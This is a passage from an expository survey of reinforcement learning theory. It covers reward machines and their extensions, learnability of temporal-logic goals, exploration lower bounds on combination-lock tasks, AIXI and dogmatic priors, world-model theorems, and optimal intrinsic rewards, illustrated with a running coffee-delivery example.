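The first four rows are in strict order of expressive power. Counting reward automata, which Bester and co-authors proposed in 2024, add counters to a reward machine. Two counters are enough for them to do anything a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, can do. Varricchione and colleagues add a stack instead. In their maze task, the agent puts each move on the stack on its way to the treasure, then removes the moves one at a time on the way back and makes the opposite of each.

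The stack is less powerful than two counters, but it can be much easier to learn with. A stack of up to twenty moves in four directions has about 1.5 trillion possible states, and a policy that distinguished them all would be impractically large. On the way back, though, the agent needs only the top entry, which has four possible values, or five counting the empty stack. Varricchione and colleagues prove that a policy with access to the top k entries does as well as one with access to the whole stack if the entries below never change the value of a state or its best actions. The top entry wouldn't be enough if Bob had to decide whether his battery would last for the journey home, because he would need to know how many moves remain.

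Counters don't allow this shortcut, because at the treasure they must hold a different combination of values for each possible route. Otherwise, the machine would accept a return journey that belongs to a different route. The number of combinations therefore grows exponentially with the route's length, and the agent's policy must take the full counter values as input.

Software engineers use monitoring languages to check a running system against a specification. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) uses one of these languages to define rewards. Its specifications can store values in variables, so they can require an agent that moves north by a distance y to move south by the same y next. An ordinary reward machine would need a separate state for every possible distance, while the monitor needs one variable, although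 this can take infinitely many values.

Programs that compute the reward directly are at the top of this hierarchy. Abel and Ho cite Davidson and co-authors (2025), who represent goals as "reward-producing programs". An automaton with two counters can already compute anything a Turing machine can, so programs can't compute anything more from the same labels, but they are far easier to write. However, an arbitrary program may not have a small set of states for the agent to learn from. In their comparison of goal languages, Abel and Ho say that temporal logic supports dynamic programming, but they describe the computational advantages of reward programs only as "diverse".

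These differences matter less when every attempt has a time limit. If there are finitely many labels and at most T steps, Alice can build a finite machine with one state for every possible sequence of labels, and it can issue any reward that depends on the label history. But the number of states grows exponentially with T. The stronger formalisms therefore give shorter descriptions of tasks with a deadline, but they don't let her specify any new ones.

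### Noisy rewards and running totals

An ordinary reward machine always gives the same reward for the same sequence of labels. In the mining task, the reward also depends on ore purity and market prices. Corazza and colleagues therefore define a stochastic reward machine, in which each transition has a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single number.

The noise doesn't change which goal the machine expresses. Bob maximises expected return, so two machines with the same average reward at every step have the same optimal policies. But the noise matters a lot to an agent that has to work out the machine from experience. If gold sells for 0.95 one day and 1.02 the next after identical events, no deterministic machine fits both observations. If the events differed slightly, the agent may invent extra machine states to explain the two prices.

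The algorithm by Corazza and colleagues alternates between learning a policy with its current guess at the machine and revising the guess when a reward contradicts it. A reward counts as a contradiction only if it lies further from the predicted average than a known limit on the noise. The algorithm converges to an optimal policy, provided that the noise in one reward can't hide another. For example, it can't reliably tell a reward spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.2 from one spread evenly between 0 and 1. It outperformed methods that ignore noise in two case studies.

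The "stock" of Ávila Pires and co-authors is another addition to the state. Without discounting, it amounts to a running total of the reward. Suppose Alice wants between three and five coffees a day. Bob can't tell from his position and load alone whether to fetch another, but he can if he also knows the total. A running total also handles the square-root utility from the previous section. The first delivery earns 1, the second 0.41 and the third 0.32, and each amount depends only on the current total. But memory doesn't help with a goal that violates one of the first four axioms, because such a goal has no utility function for a reward to match.

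### Goals without a deadline

Alice may prefer to write her task as a formula and let software build the automaton. Linear temporal logic is a language for statements about sequences of events. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". The coffee task becomes "no delivery until a delivery that is never followed by another". "Always eventually water the plant" requires Bob to keep returning to water it forever. "Eventually always keep the milk cold" allows some warm days at first, but requires the milk to stay cold from some day on.

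No finite history can settle this last goal, because however long the milk has been cold or warm, it could still turn warm again and again or stay cold forever. The monitors of Donnelly and colleagues therefore use four verdicts: true, currently true, currently false and false. For the one-coffee task, the verdict is "currently false" before the first cup, "currently true" after it and "false" after the second. It never becomes "true", because Bob could always deliver another cup. In their reward machines, however, "currently true" leads to a final success state, so the coffee task would end with the first cup, before Bob could fail it by delivering a second.

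Goals without a deadline also cause a problem for learning. Yang, Littman and Carbin studied it formally, as did Alur and co-authors, but a small example shows why it arises. Suppose Bob must choose one of two fridges for the milk. One never fails. The other has a one-in-a-million chance each day of letting the milk get warm, and that chance never falls. Over an infinite future, the second fridge is certain to fail infinitely often, so the probability that, from some day onward, the milk always stays cold is 1 with the first fridge and 0 with the second.

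Under a finite-sample guarantee, Bob will probably have a nearly optimal policy after N steps of experience. N may depend on the size of the environment and on how much accuracy and confidence Alice demands, but not on unknown failure rates. Suppose an algorithm offers such a guarantee after N days. Now let the bad fridge fail on average once in 100N days. Even if Bob uses only that fridge, there is a 99% chance that he sees no failure in N days. If he sees none, his observations would be the same with the two fridges swapped. So whatever rule he follows, in at least one of the two arrangements he has at least about a 49.5% chance of choosing the bad fridge and scoring 0 when he could have scored 1.

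The same argument works for a plain "always keep the milk cold", so the problem doesn't depend on nested operators. It arises because, over an infinite future, a tiny difference in probability can turn certain success into certain failure. Bob may still settle on the right fridge in the limit, but nobody can say in advance how long that will take.

A deadline removes the problem. If Alice only asks for cold milk for the next 30 days, the bad fridge, with its one-in-a-million chance of failing each day, succeeds with a probability of 0.99997, so choosing it barely lowers her chance of success. Discounting has a similar effect. With a reward of 1 for each cold day and a discount factor of 0.9, the good fridge is worth 10 and the bad one 9.99999. In 2017, Littman and co-authors proposed a geometric version of temporal logic, in which each "always" or "eventually" expires at a random time. If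 "always" has a 1% chance of expiring each day, the bad fridge satisfies it with a probability of about 0.9999.

All three versions make learning possible by treating the two fridges as nearly equal, although under Alice's original goal one is perfect and the other worthless. Few people need their milk to stay cold for a million days, so a version with a deadline may describe what she wants better than "forever" did. If she means forever, she can instead give Bob prior knowledge, such as a promise that any fridge that can fail does so on at least one day in a thousand. Bob could then be 95% confident that a fridge will never fail once it has run for about 3,000 days without failing.

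### Refining a specification automatically

SpectRL is a fragment of linear temporal logic for tasks that finish in finite time. Its formulas specify which region to reach and what to avoid on the way, and Alice can combine them in sequence or as alternatives. Software turns the formula into a graph whose nodes are regions of the environment and whose edges are subtasks of getting from one region to the next. Specifications like this can be correct but too coarse to learn from. For example, an agent may satisfy "reach the middle room" by entering a corner it can't get out of.

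Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present AutoSpec, a program that repairs such specifications using the agent's own attempts. When an edge succeeds too rarely, it tries four changes in order:

1. Shrink the target region to the part the agent has reached, and mark places where it failed as unsafe.
2. Add a waypoint halfway along successful attempts.
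3. Restrict the starting region to places from which attempts succeed.
4. Add a detour through another region in the graph.

Anything that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the old one, so AutoSpec can't replace Alice's task with a different one. But it may fail to find a useful refinement even if one exists, and Ambadkar and colleagues argue that no algorithm can avoid this in general, because the problem is undecidable.

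In a simulated building with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the success rate of a learning algorithm called DiRL from near 0% to about 60% on a task with several stages and alternative routes. With randomised walls and regions, DiRL's success rate was about 60% with AutoSpec and 20% without it, though training took about 390 seconds instead of 240. In smaller tests, each built around a single defect, removing a trap from the target region raised success from 15% to 85%, and adding a waypoint raised it from 20% to 90%. Restricting the starting region raised success from 40% to 80%, but some of this gain may come from excluding starting points from which the goal was unreachable.

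With a second algorithm, LSTS, AutoSpec failed on the same 100-room task. DiRL explores the edges one after another, while LSTS spreads its effort across all of them. LSTS never completed three of the later stages, so AutoSpec had no successful attempts to build a refinement from. Both algorithms had the same task and used AutoSpec, and the difference in outcome came from how they explored.

### Who holds the memory

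A designer who supplies a reward machine also supplies part of the solution. The coffee machine reveals little, because it only counts cups. The mining machine encodes that equipment comes before ore and ore before the market, which an agent with only a final reward would have to discover. The labelling function helps too, since someone has already decided that picking up equipment matters and the colour of the walls doesn't. If an agent with a reward machine learns quickly, it is partly because of the information Alice supplied.

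The agent also has to see the machine's state. An earlier system, RMLGym, did not show the agent the monitor's state, so the same action in the same situation could earn different rewards for no reason the agent could detect. Donnelly and colleagues include the monitor's state in the agent's observation, and report that agents then learn history-dependent tasks more effectively.

Alternatively, the agent can infer the machine, but it needs some other way to handle the past while it does so. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) starts from a policy that already behaves correctly after each history and infers the machine from it. There are soon too many histories to store such a policy in full, so the algorithm chooses pairs of histories that end in the same place and are equivalent under about half of the remaining candidate machines. If the policy acts differently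 after the two histories, those candidates must be wrong. In the best case, ten such comparisons reduce a thousand candidates to one. Alice no longer has to design the automaton, but she has to provide a policy that acts correctly after whichever histories the algorithm chooses, which may be harder.

A reward computed from images can also lack memory. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) presents a model that predicts rewards from camera images, and acknowledges that the model must give identical images the same reward even when the situations they show differ in a way that matters. For example, an image of an empty desk could mean that Bob has yet to deliver the coffee or that Alice has already drunk it and taken the cup away. The model would need a memory or a view of the whole history to distinguish the two cases. In the robot tasks used to test the model, two cameras usually show everything relevant.

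The same issue arises for language models, which produce text in small units called tokens. People usually judge a whole response, but a reward for each token tells the model more about what it did well. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, prove that any score computed from a learned representation of the response can be split into rewards for single tokens if the representation keeps enough of the past. It must determine which opening passages two responses share, and it must never represent two stages of the same response identically. If h(t) is the score of the response up to token t, that token's reward is

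g(t) = h(t) − h(t − 1)

These add up to the score of the full response, just as the changes in utility in the previous section add up to the final utility. In the coffee task, a representation containing only Bob's position and load would be the same before and after the first cup, so it could not produce the reward machine's +1 and −1.

Dong and colleagues' condition is sufficient for every score, but a particular score may require the representation to retain much less. If Alice simply wanted as many coffees as possible, each delivery could earn 1 without any record of the past. The rewards for single tokens also depend on everything the representation retains about the text so far, so splitting the score among tokens still requires memory, which the representation must hold.

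*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) compares two ways of giving a policy access to the past. One policy receives the starting state and the list of actions so far, and the other receives an approximate summary of the current state. With A possible actions and H steps, the experience the first policy needs grows roughly as Aᴴ in the worst case. The second policy avoids this growth if the summaries are accurate enough. The summaries can come from hand-written rules or from a model that the agent learns. The worst case assumes that experience with one list of actions gives no information about another, so an agent that generalises well across histories could need far less experience.

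## Proofs about what the learner must supply

Suppose Alice's reward specifies her task perfectly and Bob has all the memory the task requires. He still has to find a good policy, and several proofs show how much finding one depends on what he knows at the start and how he explores.

### A lock with twenty choices

Suppose the office keeps its coffee behind a door with an electronic lock. Bob makes twenty choices in a row, each between left and right, and the door opens only if all twenty are correct. He receives a reward of 1 if it opens and 0 otherwise.

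There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences. If Bob tosses a coin for every choice, he needs 1,048,576 attempts on average. If he keeps a list and never repeats a sequence, the average falls to about 524,000.

Now suppose Bob starts with a policy that makes each choice correctly with probability 0.9, perhaps because he has opened similar locks before. His chance per attempt is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so he needs about eight attempts on average. The lock and the reward are the same, and only Bob's prior has changed.

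| Chance that each choice is correct | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 91 million |
| 0.5 | 1 million |
| 0.6 | 27,000 |
| 0.7 | 1,250 |
| 0.8 | 87 |
| 0.9 | 8 |

Even a slight tendency towards the right choices saves Bob most of the work, while a slight tendency towards the wrong ones makes the work take about 90 times longer.

The prior's contribution can also be measured in bits. Writing down the correct sequence takes 20 bits. An event with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to specify, which is about 3 bits when p is 0.12. The prior therefore supplies about 17 of the 20 bits before Bob receives any reward.

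### What a success or failure can convey

A signal with two possible values carries at most one bit, and only when both values are equally likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the average information in the result is at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For the Bob who tosses coins, this is about 0.00002 bits, because nearly every attempt rules out only one of a million possible sequences. For the Bob with the good prior, the first result can carry about 0.53 bits. How much Bob can learn from a reward therefore depends on his policy as well as the reward function.

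If Bob knows nothing about the code and learns only from success or failure, no method can guarantee that he identifies it with fewer than 20 signals. He could identify it with 20 only if each signal halved the remaining possibilities, for example by telling him whether his first choice was correct. This lock gives no such signals, so in practice he needs far more than 20.

### Exploration and what the agent can see

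Bob can also learn from what he observes along the way. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes a lock in which the right action moves the agent one step along a chain and the wrong action ends the attempt. A common exploration method, ε-greedy, usually takes the action that has looked best so far and occasionally takes a random one. Until the first reward arrives, no action looks better than any other, so the agent has to guess the whole sequence correctly in a single attempt. The reward it loses compared with an optimal policy grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

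Bob can do much better if he keeps track of where each attempt fails. If an attempt ends after his third choice, the third choice was wrong and the first two were right. Each failure settles at least one choice, so he can open any lock of this kind within 21 attempts. The reward is as sparse as before, and he needs no prior knowledge of the code, but he does need a learning method that uses the observations.

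*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar point about locks in which a wrong step leads to a visibly different chain of states. To prove that learning can be hard, researchers therefore have to hide this difference. In a "rich-observation" lock, a random mapping assigns each observation to the right chain or the wrong one, so Bob can't tell when he has made a mistake. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the learner receives little information unless it reaches the end of the right chain and takes the right final action there.

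*The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) constructs locks from blocks of length L. A learner that begins every attempt at the usual starting point needs a number of samples exponential in L to find the key. Even letting the learner restart from states further along doesn't make learning efficient in this construction. The bound concerns the information available to the learner, so processing the same rewards better can't overcome it.

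If the observations have a pattern that the agent can learn, it can open much longer locks. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested an agent called HOMER on a lock that random search opens with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The lock also gives a misleading reward of 0.1 half the time when the agent steps off the right path. HOMER first explores without using the reward. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs* (2022), both HOMER and a newer agent, BRIEE, opened locks with up to 100 steps. Their success depends on an assumption built into their design, that a small number of hidden states generates the complicated observations.

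Alice can help by choosing the order of the tasks. *TorsionNet* (2020) considers a series of locks that grow from one step to T steps. With random exploration, solving the longest lock directly takes about 2ᵀ samples, but working through the series takes a number that grows roughly as T³. Each lock still gives a reward only at the end. Bob benefits because Alice built the shorter locks and he keeps what he learned from them.

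### No free lunch

No prior helps with every lock. The prior with a 0.9 chance of success per choice favours one particular sequence. If the code differs from that sequence in six or more places, as about 98% of possible codes do, Bob does worse than he would by tossing coins. If it differs in all twenty, he needs 10²⁰ attempts on average.

Learning from failures doesn't change this. Suppose every code is equally likely to be correct, and Bob never tries the same one twice. Whatever order he chooses, the correct code is equally likely to be at any position in it, so he needs about 524,000 attempts on average.

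In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published general results of this kind, called no-free-lunch theorems. All search methods that never test the same point twice perform equally well when their performance is averaged over all possible objective functions on a finite set. An agent that does better than blind search on some problems must do worse on others.

The theorems show that an agent's success depends on how well its assumptions match its problems. They don't rule out broad assumptions or a generally useful learner, because they average uniformly over all possible environments, and real environments aren't drawn that way. Most functions in that average have no pattern, so their values at tested points don't help predict their values elsewhere.

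Suppose Bob guesses that people like simple codes and starts with the 16 that repeat every four choices. He opens the lock within 16 attempts if he is right, and loses at most 16 attempts out of a possible million if he is wrong. His average number of attempts over all codes is unchanged, because large gains on 16 codes exactly balance small losses on the million others. But if people choose even a small share of their codes this way, starting with the simple ones saves him many attempts on average.

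### An ideal agent with a universal prior

The intelligence measure that Alexander considered for scoring agents comes from Legg and Hutter's *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006). It gives simpler environments more weight, which the paper illustrates with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people would continue with 10, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. Marking 10 as correct on an intelligence test assumes that simpler explanations are more likely. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable because there are infinitely many computable environments, which can't all have equal weight.

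Their measure gives an agent with policy π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward can't exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ on a chosen reference computer. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 30-bit program about one in a billion.

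On Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does well in only one fairly complex environment. An agent that keeps a simple table of which action worked best after each observation scores higher than one that acts at random. They specify the goal through a reward, which requires nothing of the agent in advance, because an instruction in words would require it to understand language.

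Hutter had already defined AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, in 2000. AIXI uses the weights as its prior, or initial beliefs about which environment it is in. After each observation, it increases its belief in environments that predicted the observation well and reduces its belief in the others. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward over all the environments, assuming that it will continue to act optimally. No computer can run AIXI, but it is a useful test case for the claims about reward because it maximises expected reward perfectly given its prior.

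The program lengths depend on the reference computer, since a task that needs a long program on one computer may need only a short one on another. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this weakness but expected the choice between simple reference computers to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

### Priors that outweigh the reward

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a badly chosen prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy. For any computable policy π and any threshold ε above 0, there is a prior, which they call dogmatic, that makes AIXI follow π as long as it expects π to earn more than ε.

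The construction adds a trap to an ordinary prior. The trap is an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from π. The new prior gives the trap a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/2.

For example, let π be wiping the same table all day. On a scale from 0 to 1, wiping is worth 0.2 and delivering coffee 0.9. With ε at 0.1, the weights are 0.5 and 0.05, so Bob believes in the trap with probability 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. He therefore values delivering coffee at about 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.08 and keeps wiping the table. While he does so, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so nothing he sees weakens his belief in the trap. Alice's reward is correct, and Bob maximises its expected value without any error in his reasoning.

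Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can have a Υ score almost as low as the worst possible agent's when an ordinary prior defines the score. They also show that, for some reference computers, a policy of doing nothing scores almost as high as AIXI. On a task of predicting bits, a dogmatic prior can restrict AIXI to a policy that gets one bit in three right, while random guessing gets half of them right. If the agent optimizes over only a fixed number of steps, some prior makes all policies equally good.

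A poor prior harms a pure predictor much less than it harms Bob, who sees only the consequences of the actions he takes. The predictor sees the correct next bit whether or not it guessed correctly, so a different reference computer changes its total number of errors only by a constant.

These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter suggest treating the reference computers behind them as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that the new computer and an ordinary one can simulate each other with short programs would not rule out every dogmatic computer. With ε at 0.1, the dogmatic computer needs only four extra bits to simulate the ordinary one. The program for simulating the dogmatic computer on the ordinary one grows with the complexity of π, which is small for a policy such as doing nothing. The requirement also depends on which computer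 is chosen as the ordinary one, which raises the same question of what counts as natural. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to show that the problem with these priors remains even when AIXI's mixture is left out of the set of possible environments.

A dogmatic prior works through the threat of permanent loss, so it doesn't affect an agent that cares only about the next reward. Leike and Hutter also mention an exception for ergodic Markov decision processes, where no mistake is permanent. In these processes, a Bayesian agent that looks further and further ahead eventually does as well as possible.

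Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp does this, and its average performance approaches the optimum in every computable environment, whatever its prior. However, it has to take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous, so it does badly if a trap it suspects is real.

The theorem therefore shows that a correct reward and perfect maximisation don't determine what an agent does. Two AIXIs with the same reward can behave completely differently because of their priors. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary priors have such extreme effects. Even with the priors it uses, the reward has some influence, since AIXI will abandon π if the reward it expects from π falls low enough.

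### Why general agents must contain a model

A world model, in the sense used here, is an estimate of the probability of each next state after each action. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to reach a sufficiently varied set of goals must have one. Their theorem has the following assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities don't change.
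- The agent observes the state fully and can get from any state to any other.
- The agent receives a goal as input and follows a deterministic policy for it, which may depend on the history.
- For every goal with up to n subgoals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

A goal can be a sequence, such as "reach the kitchen, then press the button, then return to the desk", or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. In principle, each goal could have its own sparse reward, since a checker can detect success.

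To extract the model, the experimenter gives the agent goals that amount to bets. Suppose the coffee machine fills a cup on 70% of presses, and Bob has to press the button 100 times. If he first turns left, he succeeds when at most r presses fill a cup. If he first turns right, he succeeds when more than r do. He can't influence the machine, so he should bet on the more likely outcome.

An optimal Bob turns right for every r up to 69 and left from 70 onwards. The experimenter can therefore estimate the probability at about 0.7 by looking only at his first move for each r. Similar bets about every state, action and next state give a complete model of the environment.

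If Bob isn't optimal, he may choose the wrong side of a bet that is nearly even, which blurs the point where he switches. For a true probability P, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each press adds two subgoals, one for the press and one for its result, and the opening move adds one more, so 100 presses give a depth of 201. For the coffee machine, the error is at most 0.046 if Bob is optimal and 0.065 if he has only half the best possible chance of success. An agent with long goals therefore needs an accurate model, even if it often fails. The proof requires the agent to be competent only on a small family of such bets.

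Richens and colleagues tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on varying amounts of random experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their errors shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. To fill a cup on the next step, Bob only has to know which of two buttons is more likely to work. He makes the same choice whether their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5 or 0.9 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy for such goals gives no useful bound on the probabilities.

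### Weaker assumptions and local models

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. Randomness makes the estimate less precise, and the proof requires the failure rate to be below one half.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires an agent to perform well only on average over a set of bets. Suppose one side of a bet wins with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. An agent that loses no more than a tenth of the best possible chance of success can choose the wrong side at most about 11% of the time, so its choices reveal which side is better. When the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, choosing the wrong side lowers the chance of success so little that the agent's choices reveal almost nothing about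 which side is better.

Nayebi also considers goals that concern only what the agent can observe. Good performance on these goals requires the agent's memory to separate histories that lead to sufficiently different predictions. But it doesn't guarantee that anyone can recover the underlying dynamics, because different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a related result about agents that work in several environments without being told which one they are in. For example, two buildings might have identical junctions, with the coffee machine to the left in one and to the right in the other. If Bob does nearly as well as possible in both, his memory at the junction must differ between them. This alone doesn't mean that his memory contains a full model of either building, which would also require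 enough information to predict the values of additional goals that test what each action does.

It may be unrealistic to expect an agent to perform well on every goal of a given depth. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any fixed performance standard, every non-optimal agent that acts only on the current state and goal falls below it on some long goals. The proof covers only agents without memory, so an agent that remembers its progress might still meet such a standard on every goal of a given depth.

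Lu and colleagues also give a version of the theorem for single transitions. An agent that does well on goals about the coffee machine must have an accurate estimate for the coffee machine, even if it is wrong about the lift. This version suits tasks such as online shopping, where success may depend on a few critical steps like logging in. Their certification algorithm needs the true probability as an input, so it can only check an agent's knowledge of transitions whose probabilities are already known.

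### Where the model comes from

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free route to general agents, so training a policy directly doesn't avoid the difficulty of learning a world model. They contrast this with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require explicit internal representations.

The theorem shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent has a separate component for the model or uses one to plan. A neural network trained without an explicit model could satisfy the theorem, and so, in principle, could an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term "world model" for systems as different as learned simulators and models that predict observations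 and actions together. Richens and colleagues also see the theorem as a reason to build explicit models, but this depends on explicit models having further advantages, such as learning from less experience.

The theorem is also compatible with the view that designers must build in structure, because the proof applies to the finished policy however the agent acquired it. If a programmer entered all the transition probabilities by hand and added a planning algorithm, the agent would contain a world model it had never learned. The theorem does imply that designers needn't build in a model if some training process produces an agent with the required abilities. But the lock shows that training may take impossibly long without a suitable prior or exploration method.

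The theorem partly supports Silver and colleagues' argument from rich environments, since it proves that success at enough different goals requires knowledge of how the environment works. It does not support their conjecture about real learners, and it applies only to agents that can pursue many goals on request. An agent with a single reward may need to know much less. For example, if Bob has memorised the twenty correct choices, he can open the door without knowing what any other sequence would do.

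In many environments, an agent would learn such a model slowly from a reward for success alone. Suppose an office has 20 states and five actions, and each action in a given state always leads to the same next state. There are 100 state-action pairs, each with 20 possible results, so a complete description takes 100 × log₂ 20, or about 432 bits. If Bob knew nothing in advance and learned only whether each attempt succeeded, he would need at least 432 attempts to be sure of the whole model. By watching where his actions lead, he can learn up to 4.3 bits from a single step.

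## Experiments that hold the task fixed and change the agent or its internal reward

The proofs about locks and priors show that what Bob brings to a task can matter enormously. An experimenter can measure how much it matters in a particular case by changing one part of the agent and keeping the environment and scoring the same.

The effects of different changes don't always add up. Suppose Alice tests a bonus for entering rooms that Bob hasn't visited lately and a notebook for recording what he finds there. Bob delivers 10 coffees with neither, 12 with only the bonus, 12 with only the notebook and 50 with both. The bonus adds 2 coffees when Bob has no notebook and 38 when he has one, so the experiment measures what a change does for one agent on one task. Most of the gain appears only when Bob has both, so there is no correct way to divide it between them.

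The bonus is a reward, but it isn't part of Alice's goal, because she still judges Bob by the number of coffees. She can therefore vary the reward he learns from, just as she can vary any other part of his design.

### The optimal reward problem

Alice can then ask which internal reward would make Bob do best on her own objective. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, call the answer the optimal reward. For an agent A and a set of candidate reward functions, it is

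r* = the reward r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of A's lifetime when it learns from r, and F(h) is that history's score on the designer's objective. The expectation also averages over a range of environments, because the designer may not know which one the agent will face.

The definition involves two nested searches. During its lifetime, the agent searches for a policy that earns a lot of r. The designer searches for the r that leads this agent to a high F. The candidates include the designer's own objective, so the optimal reward can never do worse than that objective, but whether it does better depends on the agent.

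Singh and colleagues developed the idea to explain curiosity and play. In 1950, the psychologist Harry Harlow described monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without receiving food. If evolution is the designer and F is reproductive success, it may favour animals that enjoy such activities because they learn things that help them survive later.

### A bird that finds more worms when eating counts for less

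Their foraging experiment takes place on a three-by-three grid. Each row is a dead-end corridor, and a worm sits at the right-hand end of one of them. When the agent, drawn as a bird, eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can see the worm only when they are on the same square. Its score is the number of worms it eats in 10,000 steps.

The bird counts what has followed each action in each situation, uses these counts as a model of its world, and at every step computes the best plan under that model. But it wrongly treats its current observation as a complete description of the situation, when the observation doesn't include which corridors the bird has just found empty.

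Singh and colleagues searched over internal rewards of the form

r = w₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + w₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. Repeating an action after two steps makes the second term 0.5w₂, and repeating it after a hundred makes it 0.99w₂. A positive w₂ therefore rewards the bird for doing things it hasn't done recently. The table gives averages over 200 sampled environments.

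| Internal reward | w₁ (eating) | w₂ (recency) | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's objective | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| No reward, so random moves | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

When its reward was the designer's objective, the bird did far worse than one that moved at random. After finding a worm, it expects to find more in the same place, and its model predicts that an action it has never tried will change nothing. It therefore has no reason to look elsewhere and gets stuck. The recency bonus makes it search the corridors systematically, even though its model is just as wrong. It still needs some reward for eating, or it would have no reason to eat the worms it finds.

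Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, ran the same task for 200,000 steps and added a bird that remembers which corridors it has searched. That bird ate about 115 worms per 1,000 steps. The forgetful bird ate 75 per 1,000 steps with the best internal reward and 6 with random moves. It ate fewer than two worms in the entire run with the designer's objective. A better reward therefore made up for much, but not all, of the missing memory.

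### Why an unbounded agent gains nothing

Suppose an agent could carry out any policy, including one based on its full history, and always found the policy with the highest expected reward. If its reward were the designer's objective, it would already achieve the highest score any policy can reach, so a different internal reward could at best match that score. A limited agent may fall short of the maximum, so a different reward could raise its score.

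Sorg and colleagues state the point about unbounded agents as a conjecture, though it follows almost directly from their definition of such an agent. (The printed conjecture compares a limited agent with an unbounded one. This appears to be a misprint, since the reason they give applies only to unbounded agents.)

They varied the size of the limitation by changing how many steps ahead the bird plans, in a version of the foraging task where it can always see the worm. Eight steps are enough to reach the worm from any square. A bird that plans zero steps ahead moves at random whatever its reward, and for one that plans eight or more, the designer's objective is already the best reward. In between, a bird that can't reach the worm within its planning horizon wanders because it sees no difference between its actions, and the recency bonus makes it search instead. In some cases, the best internal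 reward helped as much as two extra steps of planning.

The best reward can also depend on what the agent is bad at. In one experiment, the bird's shortest route passes through a dark room of two squares that give the same reading on its location sensor. When its reward is the designer's objective, the bird keeps entering the room expecting to come out the other side, but comes out where it went in. It eats about 14 worms per 1,000 steps. The best internal reward penalises the bird for entering places where its predictions keep failing, so it takes the longer route around the room and eats about 90, nearly as many as under the best possible policy that avoids the room.

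In another world, a fan blows the bird back whenever it takes the short route, an effect its model can't represent. The best internal reward raises the number of worms from 34 to 81 per 1,000 steps. Sorg and colleagues then swapped the two rewards. The reward tuned for the fan worked equally well in the dark room, and the one tuned for the dark room still earned 78 worms per 1,000 steps with the fan. The obstacles differ, but both worlds are difficult for the bird because some places don't fit its model.

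These worlds are tiny, and Sorg and colleagues built most of them to expose a specific weakness. They also tried a standard control problem, Acrobot, where the objective is to swing a two-jointed arm until its tip rises above a line, in as few steps as possible. Adding a reward for the height of the tip helped a Q-learning agent at every resolution of its value estimates except the coarsest. From many starting points, improving the reward helped more than improving the resolution.

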